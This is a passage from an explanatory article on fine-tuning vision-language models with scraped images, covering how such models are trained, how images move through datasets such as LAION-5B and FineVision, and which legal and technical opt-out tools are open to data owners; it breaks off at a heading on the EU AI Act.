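# Unauthorised fine-tuning of vision-language models on scraped images, and what data owners can do about it

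## Vision-language models, fine-tuning, and what "unauthorised" means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. Several companies publish the weights of their VLMs (the numbers set during training), so anyone with a suitable graphics card can download one and adapt it. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a VLM, these examples are image-text pairs, in which each picture is stored with a caption, question or answer. Many of the pictures come from the web, often without the consent of the people who took them or appear in them.

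Security researchers tend to call someone who fine-tunes a model on scraped images without authorisation an "attacker". The word fits some cases badly, such as a factory engineer who adapts a model to spot faulty welds. The engineer runs nearly the same code as a stranger who trains a model to identify somebody by their face, and the neutral term for both is "fine-tuner". A "data owner" is anyone who holds rights in an image or its text, or is identifiable in it. One image can have several data owners, and they may want different things.

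### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs have three parts. Qwen3-VL, a widely used family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

Software first resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares, called patches. The encoder, a network of 300 to 400 million parameters in Qwen3-VL, turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers) that record what is in them. The language model works on its own vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the connecting network, usually called the projector, maps the image vectors into the language model's space. In Qwen3-VL, the projector also merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into a single "visual token". The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as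 one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put all of this in one line, here slightly simplified:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *q* the question and *a* the answer; *E* is the encoder, *P* the projector, emb(*q*) the question's token vectors and *f* the language model.

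Their experiment shows how small the trained connection between an image encoder and a language model can be. They took a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters and an existing encoder, froze both, and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between them. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about pictures, the system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, which suggests that much of a VLM's apparent visual ability comes from general knowledge and clues in the wording. They also found that a simple classifier reading the projector's output could already tell an object's patches from the background almost perfectly, and that all 78 layers of the language model added very little. The language model in this design never receives the pixels themselves, so altering a picture to spoil training can work only if it changes what comes out of the encoder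 and projector.

### The loss, with one example

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model is, called the loss. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, give the standard one for VLM fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood of the answer. Written out for a single training pair, it is:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y_1 \mid x, t) - \log p(y_2 \mid x, t, y_1) - \dots - \log p(y_m \mid x, t, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

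The image is *x*, the accompanying text (say, a question) is *t*, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the *m* tokens of the target answer. The model predicts each token from the image, the text and the correct answer tokens before it. The lower the probability it assigns to the correct next token, the larger the penalty. The loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it.

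Suppose the caption of a stock photograph of a cellist gives her name as Anna Berg. The fine-tuner pairs the photograph with the question "Who is this?" and the answer "Anna Berg", which for simplicity counts as two tokens. She does not appear in the original model's training data, so the model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.001 and "Berg" after "Anna" a probability of 0.002. The loss is −ln 0.001 − ln 0.002, or about 13.1. After some passes over the data, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.98, which would reduce the loss to about 0.13.

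The formula trains the model to predict text given the image, not to redraw the photograph, and the finished VLM produces no pictures. An owner therefore has something different at stake from what illustrators fear from image generators. It may be a name tied to a face, the wording of a caption, or the expertise of whoever labelled the images. The formula also doesn't distinguish between ways of lowering the loss, so the model may have learned Berg's face, or only her cello and the curtain behind it.

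### LoRA, and why a few dozen pairs can be enough

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a model with billions of them takes a lot of memory. Most small fine-tuners use a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each chosen weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

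If the original matrix has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number such as 16. Fine-tuning changes only *A* and *B*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, this leaves 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, a large language model, Hu and colleagues cut the file a fine-tuner has to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

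In a VLM, most of the added matrices usually go into the language model. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) describes a model with 7.1 billion parameters, 21.3 million of them trainable: 20 million in the language model, 1.2 million in the encoder and 0.1 million in the projector. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) leaves the vision side unchanged. Its largest model, with 11 billion parameters, took under five hours to fine-tune on a single data-centre graphics card.

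In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. A small dataset contains little information, so a small number of weights can store what it adds. The experiments used only text, so applying the result to VLMs is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

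Fine-tuning can work with fewer than twenty images. In *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs*, Rao (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18 photographs of concrete aggregate, two for each of nine grades. Accuracy on 108 test photographs rose from 12.0%, about chance, to 75.2%. The run took 19 minutes on a GPU that rents for a dollar an hour. Fine-tuning on 30 micrographs of steel raised accuracy only from 60.8% to 64.4%. With 24 X-ray images of welds, the training loss fell almost to zero, meaning that the model had memorised every target answer, yet its accuracy on unseen X-rays rose from 30.8% to 73.3%. Memorising the training set evidently didn't stop the model from learning something general from it.

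Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, with a thousand examples per skill, and raised their model's score on a test of recognising art style from 53.8% to 76.9%. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter VLM to recognise particular people, with at most about twenty-five real photographs of each person, plus synthetic variants. On new photographs, the model correctly gave the person's identity, or a detail tied to it, in 94 to 95% of cases. An ordinary social media account therefore holds enough pictures for this kind of fine-tuning, though the test covered only ten people and is no evidence that such a model could pick a stranger out of a crowd.

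All these results depend on starting from a pretrained model. The model can already find a face, read a sign and form a sentence, so fine-tuning on the new pairs only has to attach a label to something it can represent.

### How this differs from pretraining, for an owner

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model acquires those general abilities. Qwen3-VL went through four stages of it, using about 2.2 trillion tokens of image and text data. A single photograph is a negligible part of a collection that size. In Rao's set of 18, one photograph is more than 5% of the data, and training passed over it forty times. A few of an owner's pictures can therefore decide what the fine-tuned model is good at, but changing or removing them also has a chance of making a visible difference.

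Few organisations can pretrain a competitive VLM, but far more people can fine-tune one, since that takes only an afternoon on a rented GPU. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the leading public platform for sharing models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Alibaba said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that more than 300,000 models had been derived from its Qwen family. Constellation Research quotes a lower figure from Hugging Face of 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own platform, with about 180 to 210 added a day through the first seven months of 2026. Both figures include text-only models and compressed copies, so neither is a count of fine-tuned VLMs.

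Tracing any one of them is hard. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used information supplied by uploaders to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models on the platform. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) examined the VLMs in a July 2025 snapshot. In 94.5% of the recorded cases where fine-tuning produced a VLM, the parent was already a VLM. But about 60% of VLM releases have no recorded parent. Some of these are new models that have none; for the rest, an owner who suspects misuse lacks even the name of the base model. Fine-tuned models that stay on a company's own servers don't appear in these records.

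The same data can be much more useful for fine-tuning one model than another, depending on what each model already knew. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised Google's Gemma 3 from 54.5% to 83.0%, while InternVL3.5, already at 75.0%, gained only 1.5 points. Prior knowledge makes it harder for data owners to prove that their images were used, because a model may have had the skill before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also list it among the main obstacles to preventing use, because a pretrained model can often recognise what is in a picture despite the protection.

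### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

Zhao and colleagues, like most of the technical literature, use "unauthorized" for training on scraped data in general and mention copyright and privacy together. That usage is good enough for designing a defence, but not for working out who can complain about what, because the word covers three separate wrongs.

Copying a protected work infringes copyright if the copier has neither a licence nor an exception to rely on. The exceptions that matter most for AI training are the European Union's exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of works) and fair use in the United States. Developers are therefore right that copying without the owner's agreement is not necessarily illegal. Data-protection law requires a legal ground for processing information about an identifiable person. Consent is one such ground, but EU law has others, including a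 "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. Contract is narrower and covers only breaches of the terms on which a website grants access. Copyright claims belong to the copyright holder, data-protection claims to the person in the picture, and contract claims to the operator of the site.

Back to Anna Berg. Suppose the photographer holds the copyright and offers the portrait through a stock site whose terms forbid automated downloading.

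Suppose a company buys a licence that expressly covers model training and downloads the file by hand. The photographer and the site have no grounds to object. Berg, the person in the portrait, might, because the company is about to train a model to name her and the photographer cannot give away her rights in her own data. She may have signed a release for the shoot, but whether a release for publishing a portrait also covers training depends on its wording and the applicable law.

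Suppose instead that Berg has agreed to the training in writing, and that the company finds the portrait on a blog that reposted it without permission and sets no terms of use. If no exception covers the copying, only the photographer has a claim.

Suppose instead that a research institute scrapes the stock site, that a copyright exception covers its copies, and that it has a legal ground for handling Berg's data. The site's operator can still argue that the institute broke the site's terms. That argument works only if the institute accepted the terms and the law lets a contract forbid what a copyright exception allows, and neither is certain.

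### The acts the law can look at

Fine-tuning on scraped images involves a series of acts, and a data owner's claim must be based on at least one of them.

- Download: a scraper requests the file and writes a first copy to disk. This is also the moment at which a site's terms and technical barriers come into play.
- Storage: the fine-tuner keeps the picture, often resized and with a new caption, perhaps for years, and may publish the whole set for others to use.
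- Training: on every pass the software loads the picture into memory, computes its vectors and the loss, and adjusts the weights.
- Keeping the weights: the fine-tuner can delete every picture and still have the result. In Rao's runs that was 37.2 million numbers, about 74 megabytes at two bytes each. Whether such a file contains a copy of anything, or anybody's personal data, is a different question from whether making it was lawful.
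- Output: a user shows the model a photograph, and it prints a name or a sentence from somebody's caption.

Different people in different countries can perform these acts. One group scrapes the images, another trains the model, a platform hosts it and a user queries it, so a ruling on one act may not settle whether the others are lawful.

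## How a picture on the web ends up in a fine-tuning set

Developers of general-purpose VLMs usually take image-text pairs from public sets rather than collecting pictures from websites themselves. Many of those sets derive from a few very large lists of links. One of the best documented is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It has 5.85 billion entries, each containing an image's web address, a piece of text and some measurements. A picture can pass from such a list through two or three later sets before anyone fine-tunes a model on it, often losing its owner's name and wording along the way.

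### LAION-5B, a list of links

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) built the list from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of about 3 billion pages roughly every month. Their software searched the archive's metadata for image tags, the HTML code that places a picture on a page, and kept those with alt text. Alt text is a short description for people who can't see the picture. Screen readers read it aloud, and search engines use it to index the page.

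About 300 rented machines then downloaded the pictures, each getting through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. (A copy made at this stage led to the German lawsuit Kneschke v LAION.) The software discarded pictures under 5 kilobytes and texts under five characters. It ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into two vectors of the same length. If *u* is the picture's vector and *v* the text's, the pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

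$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 would mean that CLIP detects no connection between picture and text. English pairs had to score at least 0.28, and all others at least 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images, even though the thresholds seem low.

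If a blog reposts the portrait of the cellist Anna Berg, the image and its alt text would probably pass the filter if the text is "Anna Berg playing the cello" and fail if it is "IMG_4471". Site owners who write careful descriptions for blind readers therefore make their pictures more likely to end up on the list.

For each picture, LAION published the address, text, dimensions and CLIP score, along with estimates of whether the picture is unsafe for work and whether it has a watermark. A watermark is often an owner's notice of their rights. The watermark estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and users of the list decide how to act on it.

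The list contains no pictures, so anyone who wants them has to run a script that requests each one from the site that hosts it. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* says that datasets with copyrighted images have to rely on scraping because hosting the images would infringe copyright. Spawning has an interest in this argument because it publishes a competing dataset of public-domain images. It is for the courts to decide whether each user's download is any more lawful than hosting.

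Schuhmann and colleagues had a good argument for publishing LAION-5B. Companies kept the largest image-text sets of the time private, so outsiders could neither inspect the data nor reproduce the models trained on them. The team also strongly recommended that LAION-5B, in its existing form, be used only for academic research.

### LLaVA: pictures from photographers, words from GPT-4

LLaVA, one of the first open VLMs of the kind now common, shows how a fine-tuning set can be built from such material. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) took LLaVA's image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs that it never released. They then trained the projector on 595,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection of web images with cleaned-up alt text. Each training example asked for a brief description of the image and used the original caption, written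 for a web page, as the correct answer.

"Visual Instruction Tuning", the paper that introduced LLaVA, used photographs from COCO, a research collection of Flickr pictures, to teach the model to hold a conversation. GPT-4 wrote the text for this fine-tuning without seeing the photographs. The version used accepted only text, so it worked from captions by human annotators and a list of objects with their coordinates. In one example, five captions describe people loading luggage into a black car in an underground garage, and the list gives the positions of a person, a backpack and a suitcase. GPT-4 used these to write a question about the challenges these people face and an answer about fitting everything in. The set has 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. In the notation of the loss function above, photographers supplied *x*,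 and GPT-4 supplied *t* and *y*.

LLaVA's licence notice requires users to comply with the original licences of the datasets and models it builds on, and names OpenAI's terms of use. It does not list the terms for the photographs, so a user who wants to know what a particular photographer allowed has to trace the picture back through COCO.

Later LLaVA versions drew on LAION directly. TinyLLaVA Factory's *Prepare Datasets*, a guide for people who train small models of this type, directs them to 558,000 pictures from LAION and two other web collections. The pictures come as a zip file of copies rather than as a list of links. The caption file's name indicates that the captions come from BLIP, a captioning model trained on part of LAION.

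These sets stay in use for years. *DICS* (2026), which proposes a way to select the most useful training samples, runs experiments on the 665,298 samples used to train LLaVA-1.5, released three years earlier.

### FineVision and the sets made of other sets

By 2025 the largest open collections were more than a hundred times the size of LLaVA's. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merged over 200 public datasets into one with 24 million samples and 17 million images. The datasets came from Hugging Face, code repositories, project websites and shared Google Drive folders. An AI agent drafted a conversion script for each dataset, and a person checked it. The scripts put an instruction such as "Describe this image" before existing captions and, for datasets that had only labels, turned the labels into questions and answers. The software also shrank any image more than 2,048 pixels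 long.

Developers get better models by merging datasets. A small model averaged 49.6% across eleven tests when trained on FineVision and 35.9% when trained on the data used for LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA.

For a data owner, the merged set adds another layer between the picture and its source. Two of FineVision's subsets contain about 1.5 million images from LAION, close to 9% of the total, and a third is LLaVA's GPT-4 set. Another consists of 5,663 samples from a handwriting database. According to Voxel51's documentation page for that subset, *iam handwriting finevision*, the original database is for non-commercial research only. A company that trains on all of FineVision also trains on those samples, unless someone there checks each subset's terms. Wiedmann and colleagues write that they adhere to the sources' licences, but they leave stronger audits of licensing and privacy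 to future work.

Other developers then build on the merged sets. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) pooled 22 million instruction samples from existing collections, and *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reuses them "as-is" together with about 85 million image-text pairs. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) lists LLaVA-OneVision data and a recaptioned version of the open dataset Bunny among its sources. These developers name their sources, but *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that few open models come with a full account of their training. Without one, an owner cannot trace an image through the datasets to the model.

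### Recaptioning

Much alt text is poor training material. It may be a product code or a string of search keywords, and it often has little to do with the picture. Many dataset builders now discard it and have a model write a new description of each image, which is called recaptioning. For DenseFusion, one of FineVision's LAION subsets, researchers combined object detectors, text recognition and depth estimation with a multimodal model to write a long paragraph about each of roughly a million pictures.

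Recaptioning takes little compute. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) used a small Qwen3-VL model to caption 100 million images for training image generators. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or two months on a single GPU. A typical caption is "A bird perches on a bare tree branch against a cloudy sky."

Suppose the alt text of Berg's portrait is "Anna Berg rehearsing Elgar. Photo: Jonas Weil. Not for AI training." A captioning model that receives only the pixels might write "A woman in a dark dress plays the cello in front of a red curtain." This caption leaves out the photographer's wording and credit, along with any protection he had hidden in the text, and the next user of the set won't learn that he objected.

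The change helps Berg, because her name is gone and a model trained on the new pair can't learn it from there. But neither of them can now find the picture by searching the captions for their names. Text inside an image is more likely to appear in the new caption, because captioning models can transcribe it. One GPIC caption, for example, quotes the label on a beer glass. A credit line across the bottom of the portrait might therefore end up in the new caption.

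Developers can recaption pictures without erasing credit. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used only Flickr and Wikimedia pictures that were in the public domain, had no known restrictions or were licensed for commercial use, and stored the licence and an attribution line with each one. Their dataset is evidence against some developers' claim that they cannot work at scale without unlicensed pictures, although its 100 million images are less than 2% of LAION-5B.

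### Routes that bypass the public lists

A fine-tuner with a narrow aim may not need any of these sets. Eighteen photographs were enough for Rao's model of concrete grades, and anyone can save that many from a search engine or a stranger's profile in a few minutes, leaving no public record. Companies have done the same on a far larger scale. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, cite Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from social media to build a face-recognition database and received multimillion-dollar fines. Clearview's product was not a VLM, but someone could collect pictures in the same way to train a VLM to name people. Researchers have also scraped single platforms for their captions. RedCaps, a set of 12 million image-text pairs, was drawn from Reddit because its users write better captions than those on the average web page.

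Research datasets also end up in products. The developers of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed that they had trained on parts of LAION's data. The curators had advised against such use in a paper, but that advice was not a licence term. DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pairs that a research group released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, was also intended for academic research. Its curators do not condone its use for deployed models, but they released it under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. That licence covers the table of links and texts, and gives nobody any rights in the pictures. Hong and colleagues found users on the project's GitHub page who mentioned downloading the list for a company, but did not say whether they wanted it for research or for a product.

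A platform that trains on its own members' uploads doesn't have to scrape anything, because it already has the files and the members' own captions. Schuhmann and colleagues mention Instagram-1B, one of several huge internal collections at industrial labs. Crawler rules and broken links don't affect such a platform, and any limits come from its agreement with its members and from data-protection law.

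### What an audit found in CommonPool

CommonPool has 12.8 billion pictures, too many to look through, so in April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1%), using the standard script with its default settings. They used text-recognition software to extract any writing in the images. They searched that writing and the captions for keywords, and ran a Microsoft tool that flags names, addresses and identity numbers. The tool raised many false alarms, so they counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

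The dataset contained images of credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. In 142 entries, a person's full name appeared with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed faces, and 20 lacked the coordinates that the script uses to blur faces.

The researchers estimated how many CVs in CommonPool could be matched to a real person by checking a sample of one thousandth of the list. A keyword search of the sample returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working link. Removing templates, fictitious people and illegible scans left 805. For 168 of these, the researchers found someone online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched the CV on at least three details, such as employer, city and year of graduation. Scaled up to all of CommonPool, the best estimate is 168,000 such CVs, with a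 95% confidence interval of about 136,000 to 200,000.

Researchers ran CommonPool's own face detector and a commercial one from Amazon on a sample of 100,000 images. In 1,445 images, only Amazon's detector found a face. Of these, 854 did show a human face, and the rest were drawings or errors. Scaled up to the full dataset, this suggests that the blurring misses every face in between 100 and 119 million pictures. Most of the missed faces cover less than 400 square pixels, too small to be of much use for recognising anybody. But any user can switch the blurring off, and the coordinates supplied for it would also help someone extract the faces.

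The confidence intervals account only for sampling error. Other errors mostly make the figures too low, because the text search was in English and left out CVs whose owners have no public profile. Even so, CVs of the kind counted appear only about once in 76,000 entries, so filtering by hand is impractical and automatic filters miss some. The rates also come from a raw list for pretraining. Fine-tuning sets are smaller and more carefully selected, so these percentages can't be applied directly to FineVision. It is well established that personal data survives the known filters, but how much of it reaches a given fine-tuning set is uncertain.

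### Why removing a link recalls nothing

Suppose Berg finds that the portrait on the blog is in LAION-5B. She can ask the blogger to take it down, or ask LAION to delete the entry. LAION has pointed people to the website hosting the image. When someone found their own medical records through the list, one of its creators replied that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Going to the website makes some sense, because a picture that stays online can turn up in the next crawl.

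If the blogger agrees, the link goes dead and new users of the list get an error message. Dead links are common. Every image in CommonPool was available when its curators built it in 2023, and two years later 21.4% of the links in the audit sample failed. But the address and the alt text stay on the list, with Berg's name in them. The picture may well exist elsewhere, too. Of the 168 confirmed CVs, 107 were on image servers belonging to Bing or Pinterest, where a job applicant is unlikely to have put them and may not think to look.

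Deleting the entry from the list protects Berg against people who download the list afterwards. LAION withdrew LAION-5B entirely in December 2023, after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Neither step erased the files people already had. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp sets, including CommonPool, 2.2 million times. That figure counts downloads of link tables, some of them small subsets, rather than complete image collections. There is no register of who went on to fetch the images, so Berg wouldn't know whom to contact.

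Sets that contain the pictures themselves, such as the LLaVA zip file, don't change when LAION edits its list. Their maintainers would have to remove the portrait separately. If they have recaptioned it and dropped its web address, as Chandrasegaran and colleagues did with their images, they would have to compare pictures to find it. Spawning has a better arrangement for its own public-domain set, which it hosts centrally in numbered versions. When a user flags an image, Spawning can replace it with a similar one. This works for future downloads, and only because the company has the right to host the pictures.

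Training on Berg's portrait and the other pictures in the set changed a large number of the model's weights by small amounts, so the model has no separate entry for her that anyone could delete. Hong and colleagues describe the removal of personal data from a model's training as a "deeply unresolved" problem, both technically and legally. Training again without the picture would certainly remove its influence. That is reasonable to ask for a small fine-tuned model, since a run as short as Rao's costs next to nothing, but no developer is likely to retrain an image encoder on billions of pairs for the sake of one portrait. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 public CLIP-type models, with LAION and CommonPool among their training sets. Developers use encoders of this kind in VLMs, so even a fine-tuner who licenses every picture may be starting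 from a model that has already trained on Berg's.

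## Opt-out signals: robots.txt, image metadata and who must obey them

Opting out is most effective before anyone has copied the image. The usual method is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. The site's operator uses it to name crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) and list the parts of the site they should not visit. The example below disallows OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot but allows Google's search crawler.

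```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

In a robots.txt rule, a slash stands for every address on the site, while `/portraits/` covers a single folder. A compliant crawler fetches robots.txt first, looks for its own name and follows the rules beneath it. Compliance is voluntary, and the server will also send images to a crawler that never requested the file.

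The CCBot line matters for datasets like LAION-5B, whose builders found their images through Common Crawl's archive, but many operators leave it out. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined websites in five EU countries. Among those that blocked AI crawlers by name, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. In Slovakia, 42% of them named only one company's crawlers. A list of names also doesn't cover crawlers that appear after the operator writes the file. An operator can cover these by blocking all crawlers and listing exceptions, but this also shuts out archives and small search engines.

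Robots.txt rules apply to web addresses, so they don't cover copies of an image on other sites. Suppose Jonas Weil, who took the portrait of the cellist Anna Berg, blocks AI crawlers from his own site. He can't edit the robots.txt of the blog that reposted the portrait, if it has one. He also can't edit the file of a stock site or social network where he has an account. The operator sets those rules for all members, although Keller (2026) points out in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that site operators often hold no rights in what they publish.

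### Stating a purpose instead of a crawler's name

Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. Site owners add a line to robots.txt, such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, to tell all crawlers what they may do with the content. Really Simple Licensing, a protocol that reached version 1.0 late in 2025, uses similar terms and adds a licence file in which owners can ask for payment. Its main supporters are network companies and US publishers. Keller, of the think tank Open Future, warns that such licensing schemes could give publishers more control over public material than copyright does.

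In January 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard, began work on a neutral vocabulary for expressing preferences about AI use, aiming to finish by August. Publishers wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI summaries. Developers that also run search engines replied that search now relies too heavily on AI to separate the two. The 19 August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two uses, search and AI training, and warns that the group has reached no consensus on the text. It defines training as using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, which covers a LoRA run on a rented GPU as well as pretraining. The draft lets whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it.

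The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is older and has a narrower aim. French publishers developed it through a World Wide Web Consortium community group to reserve rights under the EU's exception for text and data mining. The site operator sets `tdm-reservation: 1` in a file, in a page's code or in the header the server sends with a page or picture. This addresses everyone who mines the data, whatever their crawler is called. Few sites use it. Lawenda found files with such a reservation on between 1 and 173 domains per country.

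### Objections inside the image file

A photographer can also record the objection in the image file. IPTC's metadata standard for news photography supports a Data Mining field that states whether others may use the image for AI training. The field is stored with the caption and copyright notice and stays with the image when the complete file is copied. Content Credentials, a signed record of an image's origin and edits, can hold a similar statement in a format from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). IPTC's managing director listed both as not yet widely implemented (Quinn, 2025).

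Either statement is lost if the metadata is removed. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which argues the technology industry's case against mandatory signals of this kind, says web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files. It gives no rate, and practice may well differ between platforms. A photographer can test a platform by uploading a picture, downloading it again and checking whether the field is still there.

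An opt-out field in an image's metadata helps only if somebody reads it before training, because a VLM's image encoder receives only pixel values. A script that shrinks images for a dataset, as FineVision's did with large ones, can also drop the field when it saves the new files.

CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, argues that IPTC metadata has carried rights information with images for more than 20 years and should be recognised alongside robots.txt. The Disruptive Competition Project objects that anyone can alter the metadata, and that a camera's signature doesn't prove who owns the copyright. The point about ownership is correct, but robots.txt doesn't prove ownership either. A metadata field that an agency fills in when it licenses a photograph is probably better evidence of the owner's wishes than a file written by a web host.

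### Registries and fingerprints

Spawning, the company behind the public-domain image set, ran a "Do Not Train" registry and promoted an opt-out file called ai.txt. According to Keller, both ended after the company apparently stopped operating in summer 2025. Developers who want to honour the objections collected in the registry no longer have a maintained service to check.

The European Commission is considering a registry of its own. A study it published in July 2026 found the idea feasible and proposed a pilot (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). The design relies on the International Standard Content Code, a fingerprint that software computes from a file's content. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post in favour of the idea, describes the steps. The rightholder computes the code for a picture, creates an entry and records the opt-out.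 A developer who has obtained a picture computes its code and looks it up. The match is meant to survive compression, cropping and small edits, and it needs no metadata.

Weil could therefore register the portrait once, and a developer who found the blog's copy would get a match even with a new caption. He could change his mind later by editing the entry. The registry helps Berg much less, because it is for copyright holders and the fingerprint can't identify her face in other photographs.

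The registry does not exist yet, and the Commission has not decided whether to build it. The publishers' association STM objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and that AI companies might not comply with it. The registry also wouldn't settle who owns a work, as Pinsent Masons notes in *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, so a false entry could opt out a picture that its real owner is happy to share.

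### Blocking

Website operators who don't want to rely on voluntary compliance can block crawlers' requests. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practices* (2025) advises publishers to use firewalls against AI crawlers in addition to declaring their rights. Cloudflare can block crawlers in its network, before their requests reach the website, and since July 2025 it has asked owners of new domains whether they want this blocking. It has also tested a scheme in which crawler operators pay for access.

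Blocking can make a site harder to find. Cloudflare itself describes a small site's choice as allowing AI training or losing discoverability, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Blocking also depends on recognising the scraper, which can identify itself as an ordinary browser. In disputes over terms of use, courts have considered whether getting past such a barrier is unlawful. Members of a social network can't install a block or edit the site's robots.txt.

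### How many sites object, and which crawlers comply

In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that signalled an objection to AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of that difference comes from Shoptet, a platform for online shops that presets `ai-train=no` for its customers. Its template produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. On Squarespace, where owners have to switch the setting on, only 0.19% of live sites had it. Most owners evidently keep whatever the platform chose, so these rates are a poor measure of what owners want.

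The lists behind these figures came from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. To measure how much this affected the results, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of the working sites in that sample, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl. Blocks applied within a network such as Cloudflare's don't appear in the files, so the number of sites that refuse crawlers is higher still.

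Well-known sites opt out far more often. Of 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 highest-ranked, 31.3% did so. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys every robots.txt therefore loses a much larger share of photographs from reputable news sites than from misinformation sites. Developers can fairly complain about this, although they could also pay for the photographs.

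The evidence on compliance is mixed. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested bots with a series of robots.txt files, ranging from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site, under which a compliant bot should fetch only robots.txt. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Search-optimisation crawlers complied most, and the researchers were surprised to find AI assistants and AI search crawlers close behind, though individual bots varied widely. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite other work which found that the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and that some of the violations came from impostors using a known crawler's name.

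These findings mostly concern bots that identify themselves. They provide little evidence about people who write a short script to collect a few hundred portraits for fine-tuning. Such a script doesn't need a crawler name, and the person writing it may never have heard of robots.txt.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

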